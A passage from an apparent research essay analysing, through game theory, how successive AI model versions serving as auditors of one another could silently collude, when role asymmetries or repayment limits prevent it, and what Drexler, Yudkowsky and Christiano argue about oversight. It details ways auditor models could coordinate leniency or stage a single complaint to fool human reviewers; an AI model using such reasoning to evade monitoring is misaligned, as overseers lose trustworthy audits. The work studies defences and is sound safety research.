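| | Newer: lenient | Newer: report |
|---|---|---|
| **Older: lenient** | −2, 8 | −5, 10 |
| **Older: report** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

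Reporting still dominates for both versions, and mutual leniency still has the highest total. But the older version gets 2 points less from mutual leniency than from mutual reporting, so it would report even if the newer version were certain to copy its choice. No other outcome is better for both versions than mutual reporting, so the "bad" outcome of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is Pareto-optimal here.

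If the newer version could pay the older one, any payment between 2 and 8 would make mutual leniency worthwhile for both. Without payments, both could still gain if the older version were lenient only some of the time. If the newer version is always lenient and the older one is lenient with probability *p*, the older version expects 3 − 5*p* and the newer one expects 10*p* − 2, so both gain when *p* is between 20% and 60%. In a real audit, the older version might overlook minor flaws and report serious ones.

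So the skew leaves room for cooperation, but it replaces one obvious deal with a whole range of possible ones.

### When does any deal exist?

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives a condition for two unequal parties to have a deal that benefits both. (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that distant agents who reason alike can benefit one another without any contact.) Call the parties an auditor and an audited version. The auditor can be lenient and the audited version can repay it, and both choose before seeing what the other does. The derivation compares following the deal with doing nothing:

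1. As in any unequal game, the auditor gains if its correlation gap × (its benefit / its cost) is greater than 1.
2. In the same way, the audited version gains if its own gap × (its benefit / its cost) is greater than 1.
3. Now suppose the audited version can choose how much to repay. Doubling the repayment doubles the auditor's benefit and the audited version's cost, so it doubles the first expression and halves the second. Their product stays the same.
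4. If both expressions are greater than 1, so is their product. If the product is greater than 1, some repayment makes the two expressions equal, and both are then greater than 1.

A deal therefore exists exactly when

(auditor's gap) × (audited version's gap) × (auditor's benefit / cost) × (audited version's benefit / cost) > 1

Each ratio compares a party's benefit with its own cost, so it doesn't matter whether the two measure their payoffs in the same units.

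Suppose leniency lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and raises the audited version's by 5, and the audited version can transfer any amount back one for one. With gaps of 0.5, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, which is above 1, so a deal exists. The auditor needs a transfer of more than 2, because it expects only half of it in return for being lenient. The audited version will transfer up to 2.5, which is half of 5.

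| Both gaps | Auditor needs more than | Audited version pays less than | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| **0.5** | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| **0.4** | 2.5 | 2 | No |

The break-even gap is about 0.45. The two gaps needn't be equal, because a high one can make up for a low one. If the auditor's gap were 0.9 and the audited version's only 0.3, any repayment between 1.11 and 1.5 would suit both.

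Unequal stakes also protect less against collusion when the versions can adjust how much they help each other. In the unequal audit, both versions reported because a gap of 0.6 was too small for the newer one, but that assumed the newer one had to be fully lenient or not lenient at all. If it can be lenient some of the time, a deal exists, because Finnveden's product for this case is 0.6 × 0.6 × 5/2 × 5/4, or 1.125. Both gain if the older version is always lenient and the newer one is lenient between 67% and 75% of the time. They would still have to choose a figure in that narrow range without discussing it.

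### Limits on repayment

If the audited version can't repay anything, the product is zero and the auditor reports, as version 1 does in the audit chain.

A fixed repayment can also rule out a deal, even when the product is greater than 1. With gaps of 0.5, a repayment of 2.2 would suit both parties in the example. A repayment of 1.5 would be too little for the auditor, and one of 3 would leave the audited version expecting a net loss.

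Designers therefore don't have to remove every favour that a newer version could do for its auditor. If the auditor would lose more by being lenient than it could gain from the largest possible favour in return, no deal is possible even between perfect copies, because a gap can't be greater than 1. Human spot checks might also help by increasing the auditor's loss from leniency. With gaps of 0.5, the deal in the example is no longer possible once that loss exceeds 1.25, which such checks might achieve.

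A deal can be possible among many agents even when it is impossible for a single pair. In Finnveden's example, some agents want paperclips and others want staples, wherever in the universe they are. Each agent's choice raises the chance that any agent of the other kind cooperates by 10 percentage points, and the two benefit-to-cost ratios are 6 and 1. For a single pair, the product of these four numbers is 6 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is below the 1 needed for a deal. When there are many agents of each kind, an agent that joins the deal also makes others with the same goal more likely to join, so most of the cost comes from their choices too. The product is then divided by the corresponding increase in probability within each kind. If that increase is 20 percentage points for both kinds, the result is 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, and a deal is possible.

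The same could apply to two model versions with many running copies, if each copy cared about its own version's total payoff. But copies of one finished model are likely to decide almost identically, so the gap within each version would be close to 1, and dividing by it would change little.

### Three ways to choose the terms

When several deals would work, the parties need a *focal point* (also called a Schelling point), an option that each expects the other to choose because it stands out. Treutlein suggests looking for one in bargaining theory. The agents in his model never bargain, but he thinks agents who look for a principled compromise will tend to find the same simple rules.

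His preferred candidate is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The result is Pareto-optimal.
- Changing the units of a player's payoffs makes no difference.
- Changing the players' names makes no difference.
- If some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, they reach the same result.

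Several models of actual negotiation, in which players take turns making offers, also lead to Nash's solution. Treutlein's literature searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, though he concedes this may be because it came first. Language models learn from that literature, so the solution might stand out to them as well, but that is only a guess.

Another possible rule gives each party the same gain. Finnveden uses it in an example with the same numbers as the auditor's, and Oesterheld proposes it as a requirement for a fair compromise. Unlike Nash's rule, it requires a way of comparing one party's gains with another's. Oesterheld acknowledges this weakness but notes that a bad comparison would only divide the gains unevenly, and everyone would still gain something. He also finds it unclear what to measure the gains against. A player could compare the deal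 with no cooperation at all, or with the others cooperating without her.

Simply maximising the total payoff doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. In the skewed dilemma, it would leave the older version with −2.

The third candidate is the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive". In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split any two-player game with side payments into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their original payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between their own original payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the payoff that player can guarantee in the competitive part.

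If the auditor is lenient, it gets −1 and the audited version gets 5, for an average of 2. In the competitive part, leniency gives the auditor −3 and reporting gives it 0, so it reports. The coco value is therefore 2 for each party. They reach it if the auditor is lenient and the audited version transfers 3 to it.

With gaps of 0.5, the three rules give different repayments:

| Rule | Repayment | Auditor's expected gain | Audited version's expected gain |
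|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash bargaining solution** | 2.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| **Equal gains** | 2.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **Coco value** | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The coco value isn't a workable deal here because it is calculated as if the agreement were certain. Kalai and Kalai assume the players can communicate and sign binding contracts about their actions and payments, but silent colluders can do neither. Even "split the gains equally" is ambiguous for them. If they count the gains as though the deal were certain, an equal split also means a repayment of 3, and the audited version should refuse.

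Without side payments, Nash's rule and equal gains also give different results for the skewed dilemma. Under perfect correlation, the older version is lenient 40% of the time by Nash's rule, and the expected payoffs are 1 and 2. By equal gains, the older version is lenient a third of the time, and each version has an expected payoff of 1.33.

### Threats

The coco value also accounts for threats, so the auditor can benefit from being able to exaggerate even if it never does. Suppose the auditor could file an exaggerated report that would lower the audited version's payoff by 3 and its own by 1. This would put the auditor ahead by 1 in the competitive part of the game. The coco value would then be 3 for the auditor and 1 for the audited version, so the repayment would be 4 instead of 3.

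Nash's rule can also include threats, if each player's fallback is the most damaging action she could credibly commit to. In one of Treutlein's examples, this leaves a player with 2.5, when she would get 3 in the ordinary Nash equilibrium. He doubts that threats should matter to agents who can't communicate, because nobody can announce one and a rational agent should refuse to reward coercion. But the choice of fallback is still an open problem in his model, and two agents who chose different fallbacks would reach different terms.

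The coco value is also limited to two players. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of players that agrees with Kalai and Kalai's solution when there are two. A larger group would also need a currency to pay one another, and it isn't obvious what model versions would use.

### If the parties choose different terms

Oesterheld warns that a perfect plan can be disastrous if some participants don't follow it. The danger is greatest when the value of one player's action depends on what another does, as when two people must arrive at the same place. The audit examples are safer because the harm leniency does to the auditor and the benefit it gives the audited version don't depend on what the other party does.

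Even so, mismatched choices can leave one party worse off than no deal. In an example from Treutlein, two players each choose how to divide one unit of benefit, and can give one player more than a unit by making the other's share negative. Many pairs of choices would give each player a total of 1. But suppose player 1 gives herself 2 and player 2 −1, expecting the opposite in return, while player 2 gives each of them 0.5. Player 1 ends up with 2.5 and player 2 with −0.5. Treutlein thinks such ambiguity will be rare in practice, and that when it does arise, an even division would usually stand out.

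### The double decrease

Agreeing on terms is worthwhile only if there is enough to gain. Treutlein models two kinds of agent, each able to spend resources on its own aims and on the other kind's, with diminishing returns on both. Agents may think it more or less likely that any other agent they help, or are helped by, belongs to the other kind. The table shows how much better off agents expect to be under Nash's rule than if every agent pursued only its own aims. The percentages come from Treutlein's formulas, with two assumptions about how quickly returns diminish.

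| Belief that another agent is of the other kind | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units of resources | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| **1/4** | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| **1/10** | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, the gains almost vanish as the belief falls. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this the *double decrease*. An agent that thinks the other kind is rare expects less help from it, and under the compromise each kind also spends less on the other. Logarithmic returns diminish faster, so an agent loses little by diverting some resources to the other kind, and the gains shrink more slowly.

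Doubt about whether the others reason alike reduces the gains in a similar way. Finnveden's condition also includes the correlation twice, once for each party, so halving both gaps cuts their product to a quarter. In the auditor example, reducing both gaps from 1 to 0.5 shrinks the range of acceptable repayments from 4 points to half a point.

### Smaller groups that break away

With three or more parties, some may do better by making a deal that excludes the rest. A deal is *coalitionally stable* if no group could make all its members better off by leaving.

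The Nash bargaining solution sometimes fails this test. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if they don't cooperate. Players 1 and 2 can help player 3 a great deal, but player 3 can do little for them. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 4.33 each and player 3 a payoff of 5.67. Players 1 and 2 would get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have reason to leave player 3 out. The resulting payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 are stable.

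An audited version that can't do much for its auditors is in player 3's position. Two versions that can return each other's favors might be lenient with each other and still report a third. This would limit how far collusion spreads, though two auditors would still be colluding.

Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players, and if those outside a group make efficient deals among themselves and don't punish the group for leaving. But a stable outcome may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another of his examples, the players get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperation. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by working together, but player 3 then gets only 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15.

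Finnveden uses a similar case to criticise the method that *Asymmetric ECL* proposes. Players *i* and *j* can each press a button that gives the other $3, at a cost of $1 to the presser and $1 to player *k*. Player *k* can press a button that costs it $1 and gives *i* and *j* $1 each. If only *i* and *j* press their buttons, they gain $2 each and *k* loses $2. If all three press, their combined gain is $3, so *i* and *j* can't compensate *k* for its losses and still keep $2 each.

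Finnveden's method is designed to find a deal that benefits all three players, but *i* and *j* would prefer to leave *k* out. The method goes wrong because it assumes that a player's only alternative to the joint deal is pursuing its own interests alone. *i* can also consider a deal with *j*, and *j* is likely to think of the same deal.

### Which actions correspond?

Finnveden handles the mismatch between "send cake" and "send a different cake" by having both parties follow the same procedure. Each looks for a joint plan that would benefit everyone, divide the gains fairly and be easy to settle on, then carries out its own part. The auditor's part may be leniency and the audited version's a repayment, but both face the same choice of whether to follow the procedure. Neither party's position appears in the argument for following it, so Finnveden thinks one party's decision to follow it could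 be good evidence of the other's.

Lukas Gloor similarly argues that asymmetries complicate such cooperation but don't prevent it, in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality, another name for ECL. Whether two agents face "the same" decision depends on how abstractly they describe it, and they have an incentive to choose the description that produces the largest gains for everyone.

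This can also go wrong through what Gloor calls *superrationalizing*, when an agent thinks it is following an impartial rule but has actually chosen the rule because it suits its own position. Agents with popular goals might decide that a rough compromise is good enough because it will favour their goals. Agents with unusual goals have no such reason to accept one, so the first group's choice is poor evidence of what the second will choose. In the auditor example, an auditor might think it chose a repayment of 3 because that seems a natural even split. If it actually chose 3 because that favours auditors, it shouldn't expect the audited version to choose 3 too.

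Treutlein argues that I can't first form beliefs about the correlation and then choose the best action given them, because forming the beliefs already involves some choices. To work out what my choice indicates, I have to predict what a similar reasoner in a different situation would do, but that reasoner is trying to make the same prediction about me, and its answer depends on mine. He lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash bargaining solution, others probably will too". Finnveden wonders whether the procedure still works when everyone is making wild guesses about everyone else's beliefs, and when crude versions of the procedure may be weak evidence about sophisticated ones.

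These doubts matter most for parties that know little about each other. Two copies of one model with the same payoff table have an advantage because each can work out both parts of a deal and has reason to expect the other to do the same. They also have less need to agree on the exact terms. In the auditor example, with gaps of 0.5, only repayments between 2 and 2.5 suit both parties, and one of the three rules recommends a repayment outside that range. With gaps of 0.9, any repayment from 1.11 to 4.5 suits both. The three rules then recommend 2.81, 2.89 and 3, and both parties gain whichever rule the audited version follows. With perfect correlation, all three rules recommend 3.

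Disagreement over terms is therefore a weak safeguard against collusion between close copies. Limits on how much one copy can help the other in return are more dependable, because they can rule out a deal however strongly the copies' decisions are correlated.

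## Can known roles make collusion easier?

Known roles can make collusion easier when a plan requires the participants to do different things. Agents who think alike are bad at choosing different actions, but if they know their roles, each can work out which part to take. In the audit chain, however, known positions prevent collusion because version 1 knows that no other agent can help it.

### Platonia five

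Oesterheld illustrates this with *Platonia five*, which he adapted from a puzzle by Hofstadter. A trillionaire writes to 20 people who reason alike. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. The players can't communicate or share the winnings.

They fail if all of them reply or if none does. Their best common rule is for each to reply independently with some probability *p*.

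1. The chance that five particular players reply and the other 15 don't is *p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁵.
2. There are 15,504 ways to choose five players out of 20, so the chance of exactly five replies is 15,504 × *p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁵.
3. This is highest where 5/*p* = 15/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/4.
4. With *p* = 1/4, the chance of exactly five replies is about 20%. Each player is one of the five winners a quarter of that time, so her own chance is about 5%.

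In Hofstadter's original, only a single reply wins. The best probability is then 1/20, which succeeds about 38% of the time.

Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If everyone follows the rule "reply if your number is 5 or lower", exactly five people reply and the plan always works. Before turning her letter over, each player has a 25% chance of winning, five times as high as with the dice.

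Numbering the letters also reduces the temptation to cheat. With dice, a player whose roll rules out replying can't win unless she ignores it. If she does and the others obey their rolls, she wins whenever exactly four of them reply, about 20% of the time. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. With numbered letters, player 12 gains nothing by cheating if the first five all reply, because a sixth reply cancels the prize. She has a reason to reply only if she suspects that one of them won't.

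Hofstadter's readers showed how hard the dice version is for people. He offered them a lottery whose prize was a million dollars divided by the number of entries, and guessed that about 10,000 readers would seriously consider it. For that many readers, the best common rule was to roll a 6,667-sided die and enter once if a particular side came up, for an expected prize of nearly $520,000. Instead, he received more than 2,000 postcards and letters, and 14 entrants each claimed a googolplex of entries.

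### Copies can match, but they can't reliably differ

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, proved a general limit of this kind. When two agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, they can match every time by always choosing the same target, but they can't differ every time, because their chance of matching is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is at least 1/*K*. If they have to clear eight targets in four steps, they must choose different targets at every step, and their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%.

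Giving the agents names isn't enough to solve this. In one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and could take a ball only if exactly one of them chose it. With the randomness in the models' output turned off, no pair finished, whether or not the prompt called one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower". The name "Leader" doesn't indicate which balls belong to the leader, so both copies kept choosing the same ball.

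The names became useful when the prompt told the agents to work out a division of labour and take the part that went with their role. Across three settings, with some randomness, pairs then succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 40.7% for a standard prompt that included the same names. Because the prompt gave the agents the idea of dividing the work, the result shows that copies can use known roles to act differently, but doesn't show that colluding copies would think of doing so.

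In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models less help. They told each model only that the other player was running the same model, then had the two play once without communicating. Scores ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for doing as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. Several small models scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, but above 0 in games that reward matching ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a player index, but their setup did treat the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. GPT-5.6 Luna may have used that difference, since two copies with no difference to use couldn't have scored so close to 1.

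### Correlated equilibrium

Game theorists call the general mechanism a *correlated equilibrium*, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device picks a combination of moves at random, and each player learns only her own move. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from her assigned move while the others follow theirs, given what she can infer about their moves from her own. Traffic lights are an example. A driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to see red, so she goes, and a driver who sees red has good reason to stop.

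*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a game with the same structure. The row player's payoff is first.

| | Other goes | Other defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −1, −1 | 6, 2 |
| **Defer** | 2, 6 | 3, 3 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player goes half the time and expects 2.5. Superrational players without roles can do better. If both go with probability *g*, each expects 3 + 2*g* − 6*g*², which peaks at about 3.17 when *g* = 1/6. But if a signal assigns one player to go and the other to defer, they get 6 and 2, so each expects 4 when the roles are assigned at random.

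Neither player has to be superrational to follow the signal. If the other player defers, a player gets 6 by going and 3 by deferring. If the other player goes, a player gets 2 by deferring and −1 by going. A player who always had to defer would get 2, which is less than the 3.17 available without roles, but would still do worse by disobeying.

The signal can take many forms. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, counted experience, upbringing and genetic makeup among the information that can lead players to different expectations. Model versions might use their release dates in the same way, as long as each could predict how the other would interpret them.

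### Choosing the same convention

The numbers in Platonia five help only if all the players pick the same five numbers. Exact copies could choose any set before turning their letters over, even 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12, because they would all choose the same one. Players who are merely similar need a set that stands out (a Schelling point), and Oesterheld suggests 1 to 5.

In the economist Thomas Schelling's best-known example, two strangers must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he designed it to find out whether people could coordinate without talking. The most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. A slight practical advantage can also create a Schelling point. If someone asks for a window to be opened, the person sitting nearest usually does it, even though others could do it almost as easily.

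Coordinating on a Schelling point doesn't require the players' choices to be correlated. A player who expects the others to choose 1 to 5 should do the same, regardless of how she thinks they made that choice. But sometimes no option stands out, as in Oesterheld's example of meeting a member of an unknown society in a narrow alley and having no way to tell whether to pass on the left or the right.

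The effect of labels also depends on whether they distinguish the options or the players. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) points out that if players ignore the labels on their options, choosing the same side of a coin is no easier than choosing different sides. With the labels "heads" and "tails", two similar players can match by both choosing heads. To differ reliably, they need labels for themselves, so that they can follow a rule such as "player 1 takes heads".

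### Conventions among animals

Biologists have found that arbitrary roles can settle fights. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) analysed a contest in which each of two animals can either escalate or display. Winning is worth *V* and injury costs *D*. If both escalate, each is equally likely to win or be injured. If both display, each has an even chance of winning. If only one escalates, the other retreats and gets nothing.

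If two animals without roles contest a prize worth *V*, and injury does damage *D* greater than *V*, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*. With *V* = 10 and *D* = 20, they escalate half the time and their average payoff is 2.5. If one animal always arrives first and both know which, "escalate if first, retreat if second" is stable, and animals that are equally often in each role average 5. The opposite rule is also stable. Neither rule requires that being first make an animal stronger or the prize more valuable to it.

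Superrational animals wouldn't need the roles, because they could both display and average 5. If one animal retreats to avoid a fight, the pair gets a total of 10, the same as if both display. In the game of going and deferring, the pair gets a total of 8 from different moves and at most 6 from matching ones. Roles therefore help superrational pairs only when different moves produce a higher total than matching ones.

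Maynard Smith and Parker also assumed that an animal could find itself in either role, which isn't true of model versions with fixed numbers.

### The asymmetric volunteer's dilemma

Roles can also identify who should do a job that needs only one player. *Asymmetric interaction paired with a super-rational strategy*, by He, Wang and colleagues, studies a group in which everyone gets a benefit of 1 if at least one member volunteers. Volunteering lowers the one "strong" player's payoff less than each "weak" player's. The players can't negotiate, so each volunteers with some probability.

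The table applies their formulas to a group of five, in which volunteering costs the strong player 0.2 and each weak player 0.25.

| | Ordinary players | Superrational players |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player volunteers** | 16% | 79% |
| **Each weak player volunteers** | 33% | 33% |
| **At least one volunteers** | 83% | 96% |
| **Strong player's expected payoff** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Each weak player's expected payoff** | 0.75 | 0.88 |

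The strong player volunteers much more often in the superrational version because the weak players reason differently. Each weak player expects the other three to match her, so she thinks volunteering less often would hurt her four times as much. She is content to volunteer at the old rate only if the strong player's chance of not volunteering falls to a quarter of what it was, from 84% to 21%.

The strong player has no one in its own position to match. Its expected payoff is 0.8 whether it volunteers or not, so it has no reason of its own to choose 79%, which is just the value that balances the equations. With only two players, the weak player has no counterpart either, and the superrational solution is the same as the ordinary one. The model therefore adds nothing to the ordinary analysis of a single auditor and the version it audits.

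Extreme asymmetry reverses the result. In the group of five, if the strong player's cost of volunteering falls below about 0.025, the formula puts its probability of not volunteering above 100%. He et al. take this to mean that the strong player never volunteers, even though its cost is almost zero.

When roles are known, the players can follow a simpler plan in which the strong player always volunteers and nobody else does. The strong player still gets 0.8, and each weak player gets 1. If the strong player expects no one else to volunteer, it would get nothing by refusing. The players can also easily find this plan without communicating, because their roles make the strong player the obvious volunteer.

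### Dividing the work or making a sacrifice

In all these plans, a player who expects the others to do their parts can't do better than to do her own. In the running example, however, an auditor who is lenient loses 2 points whatever the other versions do.

The table compares perfectly matched copies with and without known roles.

| Game | Without known roles | With known roles |
|---|---|---|
| **Platonia five** | 20% chance of success | 100% |
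| **Go or defer** | 3.17 each | 4 on average |
| **Audit chain with ten auditors** | All are lenient and average 2.5 | All report and get 0 |

A correlated equilibrium can't include leniency. A version that receives a signal to be lenient gains 2 points by disobeying it, whatever the signal reveals about the others. Leniency therefore depends on the superrational argument, which fails when versions know their positions in the chain. Giving the versions different parts to play doesn't help either. When two versions audit each other, they total 3 points if only one is lenient and 6 if both are.

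A single game can combine both features. Suppose that Platonia pays the five winners only if each of the other 15 players sends her $1,000. Before turning their letters over, all 20 would agree to this, because each has a 25% chance of a billion dollars. Afterwards, player 12 knows that she would be paying for someone else's prize. The numbers let the players divide the roles, but knowing her number also gives player 12 a reason to refuse her role, unless she is updateless.

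Some collusion among auditors could depend on dividing the work. Suppose that four versions review the same successor, and each gains if it passes. The humans distrust unanimous praise but take repeated complaints seriously, so the successor passes only if exactly one reviewer files a minor complaint. Without roles, the best rule they can all follow is to complain with probability 1/4, which produces exactly one complaint 42% of the time. If they know one another's version numbers, the oldest can complain while the other three stay quiet, and the successor always passes. Hiding the numbers would make this coordination harder, but in an audit chain it would also restore the uncertainty that makes leniency worthwhile.

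## Do oversight schemes get their protection from roles or from something else?

Designers of oversight schemes rarely rely on roles alone. They also use dissimilar models, restrict communication, give the models opposing payoffs or try to control how the models make decisions. Researchers disagree about which of these measures would stop capable systems from colluding, and some doubt that any would.

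### Drexler's conditions for collusion

In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that collusion between superintelligent systems gets harder as their capabilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial, and that designers can easily arrange these conditions. He was challenging the common view that several such systems would inevitably collude and act as one. He had in mind systems that answer questions, such as one that proposes a design and several that criticise it.

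Drexler listed six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. The last column applies them to the audit chain.

| | Easier | Harder | Audit chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems that must collude** | Small | Large | Easier: one auditor can pass a flaw |
| **Effect of a defector** | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless complete | Easier: one version's report doesn't undo another's leniency |
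| **Similarity** | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Mostly easier: near-copies, but each wants its own payoff |
| **Communication** | Free | Constrained | Harder: no messages |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | Harder: one decision each |
| **Shared knowledge of the circumstances** | Present | Absent | Easier: all positions are mutually known |

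The chain has only two of Drexler's protections, and the running example assumes both separately from the roles. Fixed roles give the versions different situations but not different histories.

Mutually known roles even count against the chain on Drexler's list, although the chain unravels only if the versions know their positions. These views are compatible because shared knowledge helps agents coordinate when they can all gain, as with the numbered letters in Platonia five, but in the audit chain the versions all know that version 1 can't gain. The unravelling depends on a participant whom none of the others can reward, and Drexler's list has no entry for this.

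Drexler thinks designers have other good reasons to create the protective conditions. Varied systems produce better proposals, and a fixed model that answers each question without remembering the last one is already making one-off decisions. Commenters doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models deployed on the internet, or that language models trained on much the same text would lack shared knowledge. Support for the first doubt came in August 2026, when the evaluation group METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

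Drexler responds to such objections by saying he claims only that some safe arrangements exist, so an example of an unsafe one doesn't refute him. That is correct, but a developer needs to know whether its own arrangement is safe, and there is no general theory for determining this. The Cooperative AI Foundation still asks for general results on how similarity, communication, objectives and the number of agents affect collusion in *Collusion*, its call for research proposals.

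### Critics that are copies

In Drexler's scheme, any one critic can expose a bad answer. If ten critics decide independently and each has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, there is a 35% chance that all ten do. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%, the same as with a single critic. Drexler accepts that for some purposes designers must treat many copies as one source of information.

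One commenter thought that copies were reasonably likely to collude if their decision theory was broad enough that each counted the others' choices as an extension of its own. The commenter would have worried much less about models with a "narrow" decision theory, which would treat a copy as just another agent, but knew of no way to build them.

Drexler replied that some constraints work even on copies. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared information, and copies without a shared clock can't synchronize their actions. Humans can also save a copy's state and rerun it many times under different conditions to look for deception.

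Neither limits on communication nor the lack of a clock would stop superrational leniency, because an auditor can be lenient without new information from the other versions or any particular timing. Reruns could help as human spot checks do, by giving the auditor more to lose from being lenient.

Drexler also wanted different systems to fill different roles, such as designer and tester. In a discussion collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he contrasted this with amplification, which uses many instances of one AI. Vladimir Nesov replied that different prompts can make instances of one model behave very differently and pursue different purposes, which Drexler considered an important idea. But a prompt that changes a model's purpose may not change how it reasons about copies of itself. The same may be true of a version hierarchy, which also assigns different roles to near-copies.

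### Would smarter systems find a way round?

Yudkowsky answered Drexler with what he called the standard argument. If 20 systems much smarter than humans would all do better by cooperating with one another than by defecting, he saw "a certain hubris" in imagining that humans can get them to defect. Each might, for example, simulate a range of systems it could be facing and cooperate if enough of them seem likely to do the same. He conceded that some possible sets of superintelligences would defect, and that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate. But he doubted that weak systems could do enough to protect anyone from the stronger ones that would follow a few months later.

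Yudkowsky's argument assumes that all 20 systems gain from cooperating. In a strict audit chain, version 1 loses 2 points by being lenient and gets nothing back, however intelligent the versions are. But more intelligent versions might find a reward for version 1 that the designers overlooked, such as a favourable review from a newer model. The chain would then contain a loop, and the versions in it could all gain. Designers therefore need to search for such rewards more thoroughly as the versions become more capable.

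Yudkowsky also objects to giving AI systems the job of catching one another, because they would have to think about other minds and deception, which he considers dangerous subjects for an AI. He would prefer a single system that thinks only about a narrow engineering task, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds, though he expects that to fail too. No auditor of other models could work under a ban on thinking about minds.

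### Christiano's cookie thieves

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed amplification, had considered the same dispute in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). In his example, two agents each have a daily chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent gains 1. When both try to steal, the payoffs are:

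| | Other lets me steal | Other interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **I let the other steal** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **I interfere** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Interfering always gains a point, so a designer might expect the agents to police each other. Christiano lists ways this could fail:

- The agents could commit to interfering only if the other does.
- If they meet every day, each could retaliate for yesterday's interference.
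- If they can see each other's reasoning, they could bind themselves by altering their own beliefs or policies.
- If one can simulate the other, they might coordinate without any contact.

The agents might also coordinate simply because each knows how the other thinks. An agent loses 1 point by letting the other steal, and the other gains 3, so evidential reasoners would let each other steal if the correlation gap were more than 1/3.

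If blocking one route to collusion always leaves another open, a cautious designer should assume that a system with one part trained for goal A and another for goal B will pursue some mixture of A and B. Christiano takes this view seriously but doesn't accept it. He thinks the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions, and says he could assess them if someone made the argument explicit.

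### What training rewards

One of those assumptions concerns training. Developers usually train neural networks by *stochastic gradient descent*, which Christiano describes roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a case to respond to.
2. Work out how small changes to the model would affect its score on that case.
3. Make the small change that improves the score most.
4. Repeat with another case.

The comparison in step 2 holds the case fixed. If the case includes another version's choice, the method leaves out any connection between that choice and the auditor's own. In this respect it resembles causal decision theory.

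Under idealised conditions, the method mathematically guarantees that, over many rounds, the model's total score is at least as good as any single alternative model would have achieved on the same cases, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose the shortfall is at most the square root of the number of audits, and an auditor loses 2 points each time it is lenient instead of reporting. Over 1,000 audits, the shortfall is at most about 32 points, so the auditor can be lenient at most about 16 times, or 1.6% of the time. Over 100,000 audits, the limit falls to about 0.16%.

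This pressure doesn't depend on unequal roles. It would also push two copies that audit each other to report flaws, provided the score reflects the harm leniency causes. If humans never notice the flaws the auditor passes, training can't penalise it for passing them.

Christiano gives other reasons for caution. The guarantee holds only when the space of possible models is convex, so that small improvements lead to the best model. The space of neural networks isn't convex. Training might also produce a sophisticated agent with a decision theory that favours collusion, if being one is the easiest way to do many tasks well. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect this, but he didn't rule it out.

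His optimism also applies only to systems trained to choose actions for their immediate results. He agrees that designers shouldn't rely on conflict between agents that pursue long-term goals, especially if the agents can influence the design of the system they belong to. This exception has become more important now that developers give models long agentic tasks, some of which involve building AI systems.

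### Roles and payoffs in three oversight schemes

Engels and colleagues group amplification with *recursive reward modelling*, in which already trained models help humans evaluate the next one. Together with debate, these schemes show that roles and payoffs can vary independently.

| Scheme | Roles | Payoffs |
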